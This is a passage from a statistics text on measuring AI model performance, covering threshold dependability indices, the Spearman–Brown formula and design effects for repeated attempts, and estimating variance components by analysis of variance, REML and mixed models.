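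Hidden facets are a bigger problem for a statement of level than for a comparison, because their main effects no longer cancel. In the running example of one model scored from 0 to 10, an evaluator with one scaffold, one prompt and one grader finds a variance of 1.00 between tasks and 3.00 between attempts. With 20 tasks and five attempts at each, that gives

1.00 / 20 + 3.00 / 100 = 0.08

and a standard error of 0.28 points. The hidden main effects of the scaffold, prompt and grader add another 0.30. If the claim is meant to hold for other scaffolds, prompts and graders, the absolute error variance is 0.38 and the standard error is 0.62 points, more than twice what the data suggest.

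### Brennan and Kane's index for decisions against a threshold

Sometimes the level matters only in relation to a cut score, λ, such as the pass mark of an exam or the score at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards. In 1977 Brennan and Michael Kane proposed an index for such decisions:

Φ(λ) = [σ²(model) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(model) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)]

The formula comes from a measure of agreement between two tests. Suppose a model takes two tests with separately drawn tasks and graders, and we multiply its signed distances from the cut score λ on the two tests. The product is positive if both scores fall on the same side of λ and negative if they fall on opposite sides. The numerator is the expected product over all models. Because the errors on the two tests are unrelated, they average out, leaving the average squared distance of the universe scores from λ. The denominator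 is the highest possible agreement, that of a test with itself, which also includes the squared error.

Brennan illustrates the same idea with the blood pressure of 40 people and a cut score of 120. The average of two laboratory readings had a standard error of 3.42, and a person's true pressure was typically 11.72 away from the cut score. The error was 29% of that distance, which corresponds to a Φ(λ) of 0.92. This figure is an average over the whole group. If the errors are normally distributed, someone whose true pressure is 121 would get a result below 120 almost two times in five, while someone at 140 would almost never get one.

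The same averaging makes the index a poor guide to whether one model has crossed a capability threshold. In the 20-task example, Φ(λ) equals Φ, or 0.74, when the threshold is at the models' average, and rises to 0.96 when the threshold is two points above it. But a model whose universe score is 0.2 points below that second threshold still has about a 32% chance of scoring above it. The index is high because most of the other models are far from the threshold. Adding weaker models until the average was four points below the threshold would raise the index to 0.99, but this model's chance of scoring above the threshold would stay the same.

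Because Φ(λ) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a pass mark, it is also easy to mistake for the probability of a correct decision. Zhu tested this reading with 180 short answers whose correct scores were known by construction. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each answer for ten elements, and an answer passed if it contained enough of them. Zhu then compared how often the model made the right pass/fail decision with the value of Φ(λ), and calculated the index for the correct scores as well:

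| Elements needed to pass | Correct decisions by the model | Φ(λ) from the model's scores | Φ(λ) from the correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 93% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 90% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 92% | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Even a grader that never makes a mistake gets an index of only 0.54 to 0.68. This is partly because Φ(λ) includes the choice of the ten elements as a source of error, while decisions in the table are scored on those ten elements alone. Zhu removed this difference in a simulation by judging decisions against each answer's true score over all possible elements, but the index still differed from the actual accuracy by 0.14 to 0.25. The study used one grader and artificial answers, but the mismatch follows from the formula, which averages squared distances instead of counting correct decisions.

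Squared distances also weight errors in both directions equally, but for a dangerous capability, wrongly placing a model below the threshold is usually worse than wrongly placing it above.

Φ(λ) can be useful to a testing program that sorts many models with one cut score and wants to compare possible test designs for the same population. For a single model, the variance between models drops out and μ becomes that model's universe score. If z is the model's distance from the threshold in standard errors, the formula reduces to

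Φ(λ) = z² / (z² + 1)

A model two standard errors from the threshold has an index of 0.80 whether it is above or below the threshold, so the index contains less information than the score, threshold and absolute standard error used to calculate it.

An evaluator can check the threshold more directly with an upper confidence bound, although the bound still concerns the model's average score and not the most it can do. Suppose the model in the running example scores 3.0 and the threshold is 4.0. If the errors are roughly normal, the one-sided 95% bound is 3.0 + 1.645 × 0.62, or just over 4.0, so the evaluator can't rule out that the model's universe score reaches the threshold. An evaluator who used the standard error of 0.28 from the data alone would get a bound of about 3.5 and conclude that the model was well below the threshold.

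## The Spearman–Brown formula and the design effect are the same algebra

Extra attempts at the same tasks soon add little to the estimate of a model's overall average, but they keep improving the estimate of its performance on each task. The Spearman–Brown formula describes how fast task scores become reliable, and the design effect, from survey statistics, describes how little the extra attempts improve the estimate of the average. Both depend on 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts at each task and ρ is the intraclass correlation between two attempts at the same task.

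### Deriving the two formulas

Write the score of an attempt as the overall mean, plus a task effect that every attempt at that task shares, plus an error that is independent from one attempt to the next. Averaging m attempts leaves the task effect as it was and divides the error variance by m. The share of the variance in these averages that comes from real differences between tasks is

R = σ²(between) / [σ²(between) + σ²(within) / m]

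Dividing the top and bottom by the total variance of a single attempt turns σ²(between) into ρ and σ²(within) into 1 − ρ. Multiplying both by m gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

R = mρ / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) derives the formula the same way for AI benchmarks, with the benchmark question as the object of measurement and different versions of the prompt in place of attempts. R is the correlation to expect between the old and new task averages if the evaluator made m fresh attempts at every task. When m = 1, R equals ρ, so the intraclass correlation is the reliability of a single attempt.

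The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced the term "design effect" in 1965. Surveys often sample people in clusters, such as households, and five members of one household tell a pollster less about the country than five strangers do. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply this reasoning to repeated attempts at one problem. If each score has variance σ², the variance of the sum of m scores contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². It therefore equals mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ], while the sum of m independent scores would have a variance of only mσ². The ratio of the two is the design effect:

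D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With n tasks, the variance of the overall mean is D × σ² / (nm). For estimating that mean, the m attempts at a task are equivalent to m/D independent attempts. *Intraclass correlations in education* gives the same formula for students sampled by school.

The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of D. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a design effect of 1.5 makes the interval about 22.5% wider. It follows Kish in using the average cluster size when clusters are unequal, which works if the sizes are similar but can be badly wrong if they aren't. Suppose ρ is 0.25 and an evaluator makes 2 attempts at each of ten tasks and 18 at each of ten others, then averages all 200 scores. The average cluster size of 10 gives a design effect of 3.25, but the true one is 4.85 because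 the tasks with 18 attempts supply most of the scores.

### One identity with two opposite readings

The denominator of the Spearman–Brown formula is D, which leads directly to two identities:

R = ρ × (m/D)

1 − R = (1 − ρ) / D

In the running example, an evaluator with one scaffold, one prompt and one grader finds a variance of 1.00 between tasks and 3.00 between attempts, so ρ is 0.25. With 10 attempts at each of 20 tasks, D = 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25 and R = 2.5 / 3.25 = 0.77. The ten attempts at a task are worth 10 / 3.25 = 3.08 independent ones, and all 200 are worth 61.5. Other numbers of attempts give:

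| Attempts per task (m) | D | R | Effective attempts per task (m/D) | Effective attempts, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 40 |
| 10 | 3.25 | 0.77 | 3.08 | 61.5 |
| 27 | 7.50 | 0.90 | 3.60 | 72 |
| 100 | 25.75 | 0.97 | 3.88 | 77.7 |
| No limit | No limit | 1 | 4 | 80 |

As m grows, R approaches 1 and the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 4 per task here. However many attempts the evaluator makes at these tasks, they will never be worth more than 80 independent ones. By the first identity, R is the fraction of this limit that the evaluator has reached, so at R = 0.77, ten attempts give 77% of the four effective attempts that a task can provide. The second attempt at a task adds 0.6 of an independent attempt, and the tenth adds only 0.08.

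The second identity shows that both formulas contain D, which is 3.25 here. Luck accounts for 75% of the variance in task scores with one attempt per task, and for 75% / 3.25, or 23%, with ten. The variance of the overall mean is also D times what it would be with 200 independent scores.

This happens because the Spearman–Brown formula treats differences between tasks as signal, while the design effect treats them as error. If a developer wants to know which of the 20 tasks the model struggles with, those differences are what the developer is trying to measure. The only error is chance variation between attempts, and ten attempts per task average out most of it. If the developer instead wants to estimate the model's average over all tasks of this kind, the differences between tasks become a source of error that more attempts at the same tasks can't reduce. Going from 10 to 27 attempts per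 task reduces the standard error of each task's score from 0.55 to 0.33 points, but that of the average only from 0.25 to 0.24 points.

Rearranging the Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of attempts needed for a target reliability:

m = R(1 − ρ) / [ρ(1 − R)]

For R = 0.9 this is 0.9 × 0.75 / (0.25 × 0.1) = 27 attempts per task. A reliability of 0.95 would take 57, and 0.99 would take 297. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which is about people comparing AI answers, starts from the survey formula and solves for the number of observations needed to reach an effective number e:

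m = e(1 − ρ) / (1 − eρ)

Replacing e with R/ρ turns this into the previous formula, and e = 3.6 again gives 27. The denominator reaches zero when e equals 1/ρ, which is 4 here. Enough attempts at one task can therefore reach any reliability below 1, but they will always be worth fewer than four independent attempts.

### What measured correlations imply

Bay and Yearick calculated the correlation ρ from published records of two Llama 3 models making 10,000 attempts at each problem. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The values of ρ ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the success rate on each problem has a reliability above 0.999. But the 10,000 attempts at a problem are only as informative as 1.6 to 2.5 independent attempts for estimating average accuracy on problems of that kind.

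The pattern is similar for agents. Mustahsan and colleagues made 64 attempts at each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, or 1,664 attempts per model. With a search tool, GPT-4o had an intraclass correlation of 0.304, which implies that its question scores had a reliability of 0.97 and that its 1,664 attempts were equivalent to about 83 independent ones. GPT-5 had a higher correlation, 0.629, which raised the reliability to 0.99 but reduced the equivalent number of independent attempts to about 41.

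A higher correlation therefore means that an agent behaves more consistently on each task, but that its average accuracy is less certain for the same number of tasks and attempts. Mustahsan and colleagues describe values below 0.50 as poor reliability and advise developers to trust an improvement in accuracy only if the correlation improves too. That is reasonable advice for someone who needs an agent to behave the same way each time it attempts a given task, but a higher correlation doesn't make the accuracy figure more trustworthy. Their paper compares two hypothetical evaluations, both with an accuracy of 73%, one with a correlation of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. If each used 50 tasks and 8 attempts per task, the standard error of the accuracy would be 5.3 percentage points in the first evaluation and 3.9 in the second.

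The ceiling of 1/ρ applies only to averages. Bay and Yearick point out that the chance of at least one success keeps rising with more attempts, as long as the model has some chance of solving the task. On MATH, the smaller Llama model succeeded in 27% of its attempts but solved 98% of the problems at least once in 10,000 attempts. Attempts that add almost nothing to an estimate of average accuracy can still show that a model can solve a task.

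### Adding attempts is different from adding tasks

So far the tasks have been the objects of measurement. The formula is traditionally used to predict the reliability of a longer test. In AI evaluation, lengthening the test means adding tasks, and the models become the objects of measurement. The formula stays the same, but ρ is now the correlation, across a population of models, between scores on two different tasks.

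In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab, a 50-task benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 would reach 0.89 with 100 tasks and 0.94 with 200. The formula also explains how a benchmark can rank models stably when a single response is weak evidence about a model. In the same chapter, one graded response has a reliability of about 0.09, but a hundred such responses, each to a different task, would have a reliability of 0.91.

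When tasks are the only facet, the Spearman–Brown formula gives both the generalizability coefficient, used for comparing models, and the dependability coefficient, used for stating their levels. In the automatically marked benchmark from earlier, the variance was 0.50 between models, 1.50 between tasks, and 2.00 for the model × task interaction and chance together. Task difficulty cancels when models are compared, so the generalizability coefficient leaves it out. ρ is then 0.50 / 2.50 = 0.20, and the formula gives 0.83 for 20 tasks. The dependability coefficient includes task difficulty as error, so ρ is 0.50 / 4.00 = 0.125 and the formula gives 0.74.

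Suppose the 2.00 consists of 0.50 for the interaction and 1.50 for chance. A typical model's scores would then have a variance of 2.00 between tasks and 1.50 between attempts at the same task. Two attempts by one model at the same task would have a correlation of 0.57, nearly three times the 0.20 for comparing models on the same benchmark. Task difficulty accounts for most of the signal when comparing tasks, but none of it when comparing models.

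Repeating attempts at the same tasks raises the generalizability coefficient less than adding new tasks does. If an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of the 20 tasks, the extra attempts reduce only the chance part of the error. The relative error variance becomes 0.50 / 20 + 1.50 / 200 = 0.0325, and the coefficient rises from 0.83 to 0.94. An evaluator who treated this as a test ten times as long would wrongly predict 0.98, which is the coefficient for 200 tasks with one attempt each. Even unlimited attempts at the original 20 tasks would raise it only to 0.95.

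Pooling different groups can also distort ρ. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measures how well scores tell agent configurations apart on each of several tasks. Pooling the raw scores would count differences between tasks as differences between configurations, and would raise the correlation above its value on any single task. The paper therefore subtracts each task's mean before pooling. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention particular people in their answers, found a similar problem when comparing query languages. Estimating ρ separately for each language gave a design effect of 3.83, but pooling the languages gave 5.35, because the difference between languages was counted as variation between prompts.

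In that study, the design effect corrects in the wrong direction when two models are compared. The study had 2,400 answers, an average of 20 per prompt, and a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. The design effect was 5.90, so the answers estimated the overall rate about as precisely as 407 independent ones would. But every model answered the same prompts, so if a prompt raised the rate equally for all of them, its effect would cancel out when two models were compared. If any two answers to a prompt were equally correlated, whichever models gave them, the variance of the difference between two models would be 1 − ρ, or 0.74, times what it would be with independent answers. Multiplying by 5.90 instead would overstate that variance and hide real differences between the models.

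A design effect for a comparison should use the correlation between differences. For example, in an experiment on AI code editing, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) pairs the results of the two conditions and takes ρ as the share of variance in the paired differences that lies between tasks.

### When the predictions hold

The derivation assumes that errors in different attempts at the same task are unrelated. Bay and Yearick checked this with five sessions of a small Llama model, each with 256 attempts at 500 MATH problems. The success rate on a given problem varied between sessions hardly more than expected by chance, and the correlation left after accounting for the problem was 0.0007. Nearly all of the overall correlation of 0.40 came from differences in difficulty between problems. For a fixed model under fixed settings, attempts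 at a known problem therefore behave as if they were independent, with the same chance of success each time.

Agents that use outside tools may not meet this condition. If an evaluator runs all ten attempts at one task on an afternoon when a website is down, the attempts share a failure that has nothing to do with the task. The scores will agree closely, and the Spearman–Brown formula will overstate how well they predict the results on another day. Spreading the attempts over several days would reduce the problem.

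Many textbooks also require the parts of the test to be parallel, meaning that a given test-taker has the same true score on every part and that every part has the same error variance. Repeated attempts at one task under identical settings meet this condition by construction, but different tasks almost never do. Ellis (2023), in *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms*, asked whether drawing test questions at random from a large pool, as generalizability theory assumes, is enough.

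The generalizability coefficient always follows the Spearman–Brown formula when questions are the only facet, because its definition divides the error variance by the number of questions. But the coefficient describes the average over all the tests one could draw, and the reliability of a tester's particular test can differ from it. Ellis illustrates this with a true-score variance of 1 and three types of question whose error variances are 3, 6 and 9. Single questions of these types have reliabilities of 0.25, 0.14 and 0.10. The reliability of a three-question test ranges from 0.25 to 0.50, depending on which questions are drawn. Its median is 0.33, as the formula predicts from the single-question median of 0.14. From the mean reliability of single questions, the formula predicts 0.37, slightly above the true mean of 0.34.

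Ellis proved that these differences disappear in long tests. If a tester keeps adding randomly drawn questions, the reliability of the particular test approaches 1 at the rate given by the Spearman–Brown formula. The questions don't have to be parallel or measure a single skill. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, by Ellis and Sijtsma, gives a version of the proof that requires only random selection, uncorrelated errors and mild limits on the size of the scores. The result fails if the scores on different questions have nothing in common on average, because there is then no shared component for a longer test to measure more reliably.

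The Spearman–Brown formula can overestimate how much adding questions to a short test will raise its reliability. Ellis's simulations drew random tests of up to 50 questions from pools that required one, two or five separate skills. The predicted reliabilities of longer tests were at most 0.02 too high when all questions required the same skill, but up to 0.12 too high with five skills. A short test may happen to contain many questions on one skill and few on another, and its reliability reflects how well it measures that particular mixture. As the tester adds questions, the mixture moves closer to that of the whole pool. Part of what counted as true variance in the short test then disappears, so reliability rises more slowly than the formula predicts.

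Ellis and Sijtsma expect this bias to matter little in practice because people who design short tests usually aim to measure one attribute. But AI evaluations can be both short and varied. A set of 15 cybersecurity tasks might include web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering, and the reliability it predicts for a 60-task set would probably be too high. A short test can also be unusual by chance. When Ellis and Sijtsma predicted the reliability of 50-question tests from their first 20 questions, the average error was 0.02, but the largest was 0.43.

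### Averaging several graders

Ellis and Sijtsma note that the "questions" in their theorem can also be graders drawn from a population. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) tested the formula for this use. Researchers often average the ratings of several people but report only how well individual raters agree, which understates the reliability of the averages they use.

Wong and Paritosh twice repeated the data collection for WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people rate for similarity of meaning, with 13 ratings per pair each time. The reliability between the two collections was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13 ratings. From the single-rating figure, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.946 for the averages. Even when Wong and Paritosh estimated ρ from only two ratings per pair, the predictions stayed close to the observed values for averages of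 up to 13 ratings.

The formula applies to means, and Wong and Paritosh know of no counterpart for majority votes. They recommend reporting the reliability of both a single rating and the average. An average over many raters can be highly reliable even when the raters are careless or confused, and the single-rating figure shows whether better instructions might help. The reliability of an average is called ICC(k) in Wong and Paritosh, ICC(1,K) in Li and Ni, and ICC(2) in Shieh (2015).

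The WordSim raters were interchangeable workers from an online marketplace, but AI graders are harder to treat as interchangeable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses the formula to predict the reliability of a panel of five AI graders from different companies. It describes them as only roughly interchangeable and treats the result as an upper bound. The result may not be an upper bound, however, because the calculation averages only the correlations between one chosen grader and each of the other four. The correlations for the six pairs among those four could be higher or lower.

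The seven models in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* each rated the same items repeatedly, and in one half of the study the correlations between a model's repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of ten such ratings would have a reliability of at least 0.91. This is how reliably the average measures the model's own tendency to accept the item, including any mistake the model makes consistently. Because the correlations are at least 0.50, the effective number of ratings can't exceed two, however many times the evaluator asks.

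### Why one correlation is not enough for several facets

In both formulas, whatever two scores have in common determines ρ. With several facets, scores can share a task and also a scaffold, a prompt, a grader or even an attempt, and each combination has its own correlation. In the running example, an evaluator could obtain ten scores for each task in at least three ways:

| Source of the ten scores per task | Correlation between two scores | Spearman–Brown reliability | Share of variance due to the task alone |
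|---|---|---|---|
| Ten graders mark one attempt | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Ten attempts with one scaffold, prompt and grader | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Ten attempts, each with a different scaffold, prompt and grader | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The evaluator uses the same set of scaffolds, prompts and graders for every task, so their main effects don't affect differences between tasks. When ten graders mark the same attempt, their scores share the variance from task (0.55), task × scaffold (0.30), task × prompt (0.05) and attempt (2.60). This shared variance is 3.50, and the total variance of a single score across tasks and attempts is 4.00, so the correlation between graders is 0.88. The average of the ten scores therefore has a reliability of 0.99 as a measure of how good those particular attempts were. But most of the shared variance is luck in the attempt, and only 15% of the variance in the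 averages reflects how hard the tasks are for the model in general.

The Spearman–Brown figures fall from the top of the table to the bottom while the share due to the task rises. An evaluator who chose the design with the highest reliability coefficient would pick the worst one for learning about the tasks. The last two columns agree only in the bottom row, where the task is the only thing that two scores for the same task have in common.

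The design effect has a similar problem, because it assumes that scores from different clusters are independent. With a single grader they are not, since a strict grader lowers the scores on every task. In the running example, 20 tasks with ten attempts each seemed to be worth 61.5 independent attempts. For a claim that covers other scaffolds, prompts and graders, the variance of the average also includes their hidden main effects of 0.30, so it is 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.015 = 0.365. A single score with its own randomly drawn task, scaffold, prompt and grader has a variance of 4.30. The 200 scores are therefore worth 4.30 / 0.365, or about 12 such scores, fewer than the number of tasks. Even unlimited tasks and attempts would be worth only about 14.

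This problem arises with prompts in Li and Ni's study, which measured the difficulty of benchmark questions under several wordings of the instructions and several orders of the answer options. Difficulty measured with a single combination of wording and order had a reliability of at most 0.65 for any model. If one wording makes every question easier, the simple intraclass correlation counts the shift as noise within each question. When they report the reliability of a score or a question's difficulty, Li and Ni therefore switch to the crossed form of generalizability theory, which estimates such shifts separately.

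An evaluator who has the separate variance components can calculate any of these correlations. *Interrater Reliability for Multilevel Data* does this for ratings of people within groups, deriving one reliability coefficient for individuals and another for groups from the same components. But an evaluator can't recover the components from a single correlation. A correlation of 0.25 between attempts is compatible with a task × scaffold variance of zero or of 1.00, so the evaluator can't use it to predict the effect of changing the scaffold.

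## Estimating the variance components from evaluation data

An evaluator has to vary the tasks, scaffolds and graders to estimate how much each contributes to the variance of scores. Psychometricians call this a generalizability study, or G study, and an AI evaluator would usually run one as a pilot. Analysis of variance, restricted maximum likelihood and Bayesian multilevel models can all estimate variance components from its scores. NCME's module notes that the methods usually agree closely unless one of the estimates is negative. Their estimates also differ when combinations of conditions are missing or a facet has few conditions, and both are common in AI evaluation.

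### Analysis of variance for models and tasks

Suppose three models each make one attempt at the same four tasks, and a program scores the attempts from 0 to 10:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Model B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Model C | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The model averages are 7, 5 and 3. Their squared distances from the grand mean add up to 8, and dividing by 2 (one less than the number of models, because the grand mean comes from the same scores) gives a variance of 4. This slightly overestimates the variance between models, because each average also includes the model's luck and its particular strengths on these four tasks, which would spread the averages out even if the models were equally good. Task difficulty doesn't add to the spread, because every model attempted the same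 tasks.

The excess can be calculated from what remains of each score after subtracting the grand mean, the model's effect and the task's effect. For model A on task 1, the remainder is 10 − 5 − 2 − 2 = 1. The squares of the twelve remainders add up to 6. The remainders must add up to zero for each model and each task, so only (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 of them can vary freely. Dividing the sum of squares by this number gives a variance of 6 / 6 = 1. Each model's average covers four tasks, so the excess is a quarter of this variance, or 0.25. The estimated variance between models is therefore 4 − 0.25 = 3.75.

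Textbooks do the same calculation with mean squares. For n(m) models and n(t) tasks,

MS(model) = n(t) × Σ(model average − grand mean)² / [n(m) − 1]

MS(task) = n(m) × Σ(task average − grand mean)² / [n(t) − 1]

MS(model × task) = Σ(remainder)² / {[n(m) − 1] × [n(t) − 1]}

The divisors are called degrees of freedom. Theory gives the expected value of each mean square in terms of the variance components, and the evaluator sets the observed values equal to the expected ones and solves:

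| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected value | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | 16 | σ²(model × task) + 4σ²(model) | (16 − 1) / 4 = 3.75 |
| Task | 3 | 10 | σ²(model × task) + 3σ²(task) | (10 − 1) / 3 = 3.00 |
| Model × task, with chance | 6 | 1 | σ²(model × task) | 1.00 |

More facets only make the subtraction longer. If several graders mark every attempt, Brennan gives the variance between models as

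σ²(model) = [MS(model) − MS(model × task) − MS(model × grader) + MS(model × task × grader)] / [n(t) × n(g)]

where n(g) is the number of graders. Both of the subtracted mean squares contain the three-way remainder, so the formula adds it back once.

Analysis of variance is the best place to start if every model has attempted every task the same number of times. The evaluator can do it in a spreadsheet, and the estimates are unbiased even if the scores are not normally distributed. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes it as the least demanding of the methods but also the crudest, because it uses only simple summaries of the data.

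### Why a pilot needs repeated attempts

Model A scored one point more on task 1 than its average and the task's difficulty would predict. It may be especially good at that task, or it may have been lucky. One attempt isn't enough to tell which, so the last row of the table combines the model × task interaction with chance.

This matters when the evaluator decides how many attempts to make. In the earlier benchmark with 20 automatically marked tasks, the interaction and chance together had a variance of 2.00. Two different splits of that total give the same results in a pilot with one attempt per task, but very different predictions for ten attempts:

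| Interaction variance | Chance variance | Relative error variance, 1 attempt per task | Relative error variance, 10 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.100 | 0.0325 |
| 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.0775 |

In the first case the extra attempts would remove two-thirds of the error variance, and in the second less than a quarter.

A second attempt at each task solves the problem. Two attempts by the same model at the same task differ only by chance, so half the average squared difference between them estimates the chance variance. With r attempts for every pairing of model and task, the expected mean squares are

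expected MS(within pairings) = σ²(chance)

expected MS(model × task) = σ²(chance) + r × σ²(model × task)

In the first case above, two attempts per task would give mean squares of about 1.50 for chance and 2.50 for the interaction, so the interaction variance is (2.50 − 1.50) / 2 = 0.50. Ten models with two attempts at each of 20 tasks provide 200 degrees of freedom for estimating the chance variance, so a pilot seldom needs more than two or three attempts per task. If the pilot shows that new tasks are a better use of the money than repeated attempts, the main evaluation can use one attempt per task. Its error then depends only on the sum of the interaction and chance variances, which single attempts can estimate.

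*Same Text, Different Numbers*, in which seven language models scored the same calls, has the same limitation. On average, only 34.4% of the variance in a score came from differences between calls. The remainder mixes random noise with consistent differences in how particular models score particular calls. Scoring each call several times with the same model would help if the remainder is mostly noise, but only adding more models would help if it is mostly consistent differences.

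### Restricted maximum likelihood and missing cells

Tables of AI evaluation results often have empty cells because developers skip expensive models, benchmarks gain tasks after some models have been tested, and runs crash. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes these tables as often surprisingly sparse or oddly shaped.

If nobody had run model C on tasks 3 and 4, its average would be 5 instead of 3, the same as model B's. But B outscored C by 6 points to 5 on each of the two tasks that both attempted. Simple averages miss this difference, and they no longer separate model effects from task effects. *An overview of variance component estimation* (1995) points out that unbiasedness is the only optimal property that analysis of variance keeps when data are unbalanced. Analysts can still use an adapted version that Charles Henderson introduced in 1953, which *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability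 Analyses* explains, but most now prefer likelihood methods.

Maximum likelihood finds the variance components that make the observed scores most probable, usually assuming that the effects are normally distributed. It can be used even when some cells are missing. But it treats estimated averages as if they were known exactly, which is like computing a variance by dividing by the number of models instead of one less. Restricted maximum likelihood, or REML, corrects this by removing the averages and any other fixed effects, then fitting the components to the remaining variation. The two methods can give very different results. In a data set with only two columns, reported by Corbeil and Searle (1976) in *Restricted Maximum Likelihood (REML) Estimation of Variance Components in the Mixed Model*, the ratio of column variance to error variance was 10.81 by ordinary maximum likelihood and 21.55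 by REML. Analysis of variance also gave 21.55, and in general REML matches it when the data are balanced and no estimate is negative.

Lynch and Walsh (1998), writing for geneticists, say REML is clearly the preferred method for large data sets with a complex structure, and many AI data sets fit that description. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), a study of AI search systems, used mixed models (models with both fixed and random effects) instead of analysis of variance because its data sets contained different numbers of queries and each query belonged to only one data set.

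No estimation method can correct for every kind of missing data. If an evaluator skips the hard tasks for models that failed the easy ones, REML can allow for the missing scores because the results on the easy tasks explain why they are missing. If the evaluator deletes runs that timed out, and most of those runs would have failed, the bias can't be detected from the remaining scores. And if every developer tests its own model only in its own scaffold, no number of scores can separate the variance between models from the variance between scaffolds.

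### Pass/fail scores and the choice of scale

For pass/fail scores, the chance variance of an attempt is p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of passing that task. Replacing p with the observed pass rate gives an estimate that is too small on average, and multiplying by r / (r − 1), where r is the number of attempts, corrects it. With one attempt, the observed rate is always 0 or 1, so the uncorrected estimate is always zero and the correction would divide by zero. Estimating this variance therefore requires repeated attempts at the same task. With only one attempt per task, a model that has a 50% chance of passing each task produces the same kind of data as a model that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest.

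Effects on a pass rate also can't simply add up, because no rate can go below 0% or above 100%. Many analysts therefore work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which has no limits. A pass rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 88% has 2, and 12% has −2. A basic model for pass/fail scores is

log-odds of a pass = model's ability − task's difficulty + model × task interaction

Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale. Suppose model A's log-odds of passing are two units higher than model B's on every task, so model and task do not interact in log-odds. They still interact strongly in percentage points. On an easy task A might pass 88% of the time and B 50%, a gap of 38 points, while on a hard task A might pass 12% of the time and B 2%, a gap of 10 points.

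The intraclass correlation also differs between the probability and log-odds scales. When a model's long-run pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, as in Miller's example, the correlation between two attempts at the same task is 1/3. The log-odds of those pass rates have a variance of π²/3, or 3.29. Statisticians usually assign chance the same variance on the log-odds scale, so the correlation there is 3.29 / 6.58 = 1/2. An evaluator who used 1/2 in the design effect would underestimate the information in repeated attempts. Stanford AIMS Lab also defines an "idealized" reliability on the log-odds scale, which no real test can reach because it leaves out chance.

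Log-odds are better for fitting the statistical model, especially when many pass rates are close to 0 or 1, but the error of a reported pass rate depends on the variance components on the probability scale. An evaluator who has estimated the components in log-odds can convert them by using them to simulate many AI models and tasks, turning each result into a probability and recalculating the variances.

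### NIST's mixed models for benchmarks

NIST's AI 800-3 report used a model of this kind, a generalized linear mixed model, to analyze 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). The report calls a model's accuracy on the fixed questions benchmark accuracy, and its accuracy on all similar questions generalized accuracy. The error variance of generalized accuracy is the variance of a mean score given earlier, σ²(between) / n + σ²(within) / (n × m), for n questions with m attempts at each. The error variance of benchmark accuracy is only the second term, because the questions are fixed.

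With 200 questions, ten attempts at each and Miller's evenly spread pass rates, the standard error would be 0.9 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 2.2 for generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, the web page announcing the publication, notes that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It adds that the usual formula, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals too wide for benchmark accuracy.

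The mixed model produced the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, while its accuracy estimates were similar to those from the other methods. One likely reason is that it analyzes all 22 AI models together, so each model's answers help estimate how hard the questions are. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions about the data, and NIST says evaluators can check some of them.

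A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables of penguins and the other with logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. The models answered each penguin question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more from one penguin question to another. A single model with a fixed 83% pass rate has a total score variance of 0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14, so less variance within questions means more between them. Repeated attempts at the same questions would therefore improve an estimate of generalized accuracy more on the logic task, while new questions are needed on the penguin task.

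The statistical model also estimated each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the AI models, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for these models. Choosing tasks by such labels might therefore not produce a balanced set.

### Bayesian models for small agent tests

A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the values that are plausible before the test, and updates it with the scores to give a posterior distribution. REML gives a single best estimate of each variance component, which the evaluator typically treats as exact. A Bayesian analysis includes the uncertainty about the components in the final result, which matters most when there is little data.

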